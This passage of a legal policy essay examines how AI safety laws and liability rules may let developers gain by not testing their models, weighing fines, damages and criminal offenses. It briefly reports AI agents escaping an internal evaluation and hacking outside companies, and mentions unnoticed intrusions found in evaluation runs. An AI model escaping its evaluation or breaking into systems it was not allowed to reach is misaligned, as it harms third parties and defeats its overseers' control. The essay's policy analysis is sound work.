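Suppose the founder's company has grown large enough for these rules to apply, and her newest model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. She can comply with SB 53 without finding out that the model can do this.

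The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack on a hospital by a person following the model's advice probably falls outside the definition, however many patients it harms, because the person is directing it. Suicides that a chatbot encourages also fall outside it, because they happen one at a time.

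Even for the risks the law covers, the founder decides what level of danger matters and how to test for it. Her framework could promise a multiple-choice quiz on computer security, and her published summary could truthfully report that the model did poorly. An Illinois auditor might not change much. The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), but one who only checks whether the company kept its promises would find that it had kept them.

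A decent argument for letting developers choose is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for this reason. Wagner's short list of tests would also have trouble keeping up.

Following the procedures can become a substitute for looking for problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the oversight system in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while the formal procedures continued as usual.

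Some parts of SB 53 make ignorance riskier. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable. A developer that says it has "no evidence" that its model could help make a biological weapon, but hasn't tested for this, may be breaking the law even if the statement is literally true. The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, and large developers must give them a way to report it anonymously inside the company. Because the frameworks are public, anyone can see, before anyone has been injured, that a developer has left out a test that its rivals run.

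The duty to report incidents does less to remove the option of ignorance. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. This is close to a "reason to know" rule, so the developer does not have to look for incidents.

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. About 700 agents took part. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, cites a legal analysis that found arguably none of the new state laws required anyone to report the incident. Anthropic then voluntarily reviewed its own evaluation runs, and found and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before.

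A quiz would be a poor way to comply with the European rule, because it hardly reflects the state of the art if the founder's rivals run simulated attacks. The Commission can also demand access to the model and test it itself. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader than California's, and the voluntary code of practice for these models lists cyberattacks as a risk to assess. But "state of the art" means little where experts have no agreed test, as with hidden deception, and officials may not think to ask about a danger the developer has never mentioned.

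The Accord leaves companies the most room to remain ignorant. They are due to hire auditors by December 31 but have until January 31 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor may start work before there is much to audit. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

The reports to the board may be the Accord's most useful part. Basu (2026) mentions, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, another test might not have helped, because the executives already had warnings. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would make such warnings harder to suppress, and directors who consciously ignored them could be breaching their duty to the company.

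### When breaking a rule is evidence of negligence

The hospital's patients can sue the founder for negligence and use the founder's violation of the RAISE Act as evidence, but they cannot sue for the violation itself because the Act expressly creates no private right of action.

In many states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. In 1920 Cardozo applied this rule to a man who drove a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. In other states, the violation raises a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, or is just some evidence of negligence.

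The patients would have trouble using SB 53 or the RAISE Act this way, because legislators wrote both laws to address catastrophes, not an attack on one hospital. A New York judge might also think that letting the violation settle a negligence case would in effect create a private right of action. But by its terms, the RAISE Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so the judge could reasonably let jurors weigh the violation along with the other evidence.

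The patients would still have to prove that the founder's violation harmed them. If she published her framework a month late, she broke the law, but the delay did not injure anyone. Even if she skipped a required test, they would have to show that running it would have prevented the attack.

A broken promise may help plaintiffs more. Suppose the founder's framework promises a two-week simulated attack for every model, and she cancels it for this one. Jurors can infer from the promise that she considered the test affordable and worthwhile, and experts can tell which test to run on the stored model. The promise does not settle the case, because courts usually treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care and not as the legal standard. Treating them as the standard would make a company with strict rules easier to sue than one with none.

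Lawyers still have a reason to keep such promises vague, but a developer that promises nothing can still be held liable. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, already carry legal weight because American courts can look beyond common practice, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. A developer that fully complies with a statute can also lose, because safety statutes normally set a minimum and a jury can decide that a reasonable developer would have done more.

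Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Judges will have to decide whether the AI Act's duty to evaluate models is such a requirement.

### Changing what a developer gains by not looking

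The figures from the cleaning spray example show how strong a reform has to be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI model has already done $100 million of harm, and a test for it costs $1 million. Victims could prove their claims in 20 percent of cases without a test and in 90 percent with a bad test result. The table shows the developer's expected costs under different rules, in millions of dollars.

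| Rule | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 2 | 10 |
| Double damages if the developer did not test | 4 | 10 |
| A certain $3 million fine for not testing | 5 | 10 |
| Courts may not use the test results | 2 | 3 |
| The $3 million fine, and courts may not use the results | 5 | 3 |

A fine for not testing directly reduces the payoff of ignorance because it doesn't depend on a victim proving anything, but it has to be large enough. In this example, New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, would cost less than the test even if the developer were certain to pay it. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, so a 3 percent chance of paying it would make testing cheaper.

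Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or to employ independent evaluators. If the award depended only on that failure, a victim would not have to prove that the founder had suspected anything, which punitive damages often require. The best objection is that only victims who win their cases can collect. A developer that expects nobody to trace the harm to its model has little to fear from double damages. In this example, the award would have to be five times the harm for testing to cost no more than not testing. Unless the multiplier is very large, extra damages mostly punish developers that are already liable despite their ignorance.

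His proposal to let jurors infer carelessness from a model's plainly wrongful behavior, which he calls a malfunction doctrine, would do more in the cases it covers. These include behavior that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, but probably not the hospital attack. American product liability law already has a similar doctrine, and the European directive presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction causes the damage. The victims of Weil's phishing agent would no longer have to name a precaution that would have stopped it. (They would also need another of Ramakrishnan's reforms, which would extend the duty of care to financial losses from such behavior.)

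This rule removes much of what the developer gained by having no records, because only a company that had tested carefully would have results to show the jury. But jurors who see only a model's worst conversation may blame a careful company for something no test would have caught, which would bring the rule close to the strict liability that Ramakrishnan wants to avoid.

Legal protection for developers that test and disclose lowers the cost of testing instead of raising the cost of not testing. American law does something similar for plane crashes, since victims cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. In the table, keeping the results out of court cuts the cost of testing from $10 million to $3 million. Not testing still costs $1 million less, which is the price of the test itself. Adding the $3 million fine to this protection makes testing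 the less expensive choice, but the fine alone does not.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a different kind of protection, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. AI developers could earn a similar cap if a federal body certified their safety practices.

As Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The loss the developer is spared therefore falls largely on victims. In the example, a bad test result would let another 70 percent of victims prove their claims, but the protection keeps it out of court. Those victims would be no worse off than if the developer had never tested, but this is little comfort to someone whose injury is explained in the company's own files. A developer could also discover that its model was dangerous and keep selling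 it. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting only developers that publish bad results promptly, and only for harm that happened before the test.

Slabe would make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI systems. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system had caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He models this offense on a 2023 British law under which a large organization is guilty of an offense if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud.

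The prosecution would not have to show what anyone knew or suspected, so it would not need the doctrine of willful blindness. A founder who had skipped an obvious test would struggle to prove that her precautions were reasonable. Slabe prefers allowing this defense to imposing strict liability, because he thinks convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express.

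The strongest objection to Slabe's proposed offense is that it would convict companies of a serious crime for carelessness, and would presume they were careless unless they proved otherwise. Slabe accepts that it is essentially a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed. He also concedes that such offenses rarely produce convictions, though he hopes this one would change how the industry behaves. The offense requires proof that an AI system caused the harm, so a developer that expects nobody to trace the harm would still gain by not testing. The offense would punish that developer's ignorance only after the harm had occurred, and probably not often.

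Making it a crime not to look would avoid this gap. Slabe notes that Congress has criminalized willfully failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering, the failure central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A similar law could punish an AI developer for having no serious testing program even if its models never hurt anyone, much as Husak and Callender's proposed offense would cover a courier whose suitcase was empty. But prosecutors would have to prove that the program was inadequate, which would be easy if the developer ran no tests but much harder if it ran a dozen and left out the most important one.
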